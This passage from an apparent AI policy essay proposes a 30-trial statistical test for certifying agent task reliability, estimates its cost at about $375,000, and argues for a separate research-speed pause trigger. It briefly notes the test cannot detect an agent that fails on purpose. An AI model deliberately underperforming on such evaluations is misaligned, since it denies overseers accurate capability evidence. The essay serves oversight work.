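| 70 percent | 73 percent |
| 80 percent | 97 percent |
| 90 percent | more than 99.9 percent |

This test avoids most of the argument about who bears the burden of proof, because every possible result supports a conclusion at the 95 percent confidence level. Eleven or more failures in 30 trials rule out 80 percent reliability, while ten or fewer certify at least 50 percent. A developer that has to pause cannot say that its agent merely lacked a long enough record, because the test has shown that the agent completes at least half of such tasks.

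By the earlier estimates, agents take 6 to 12 months to go from 50 to 80 percent success at a given task length, so an evaluator would need to test every major version during that time. With one human attempt per task, the suite would cost about $375,000, excluding task design. The evaluator would also need spare tasks in case some leak or are broken.

The test would not detect an agent that fails on purpose, and it covers only work that the evaluator can grade. The policy should therefore have a separate trigger for research speed, and the developer should again bear the burden of proof. With an interval like METR's, a developer could rule out a doubling of research speed only if its estimated acceleration were below about 1.4. Anthropic's estimate of 1.9 would not meet that standard, so the company would now have to pause or produce better evidence.
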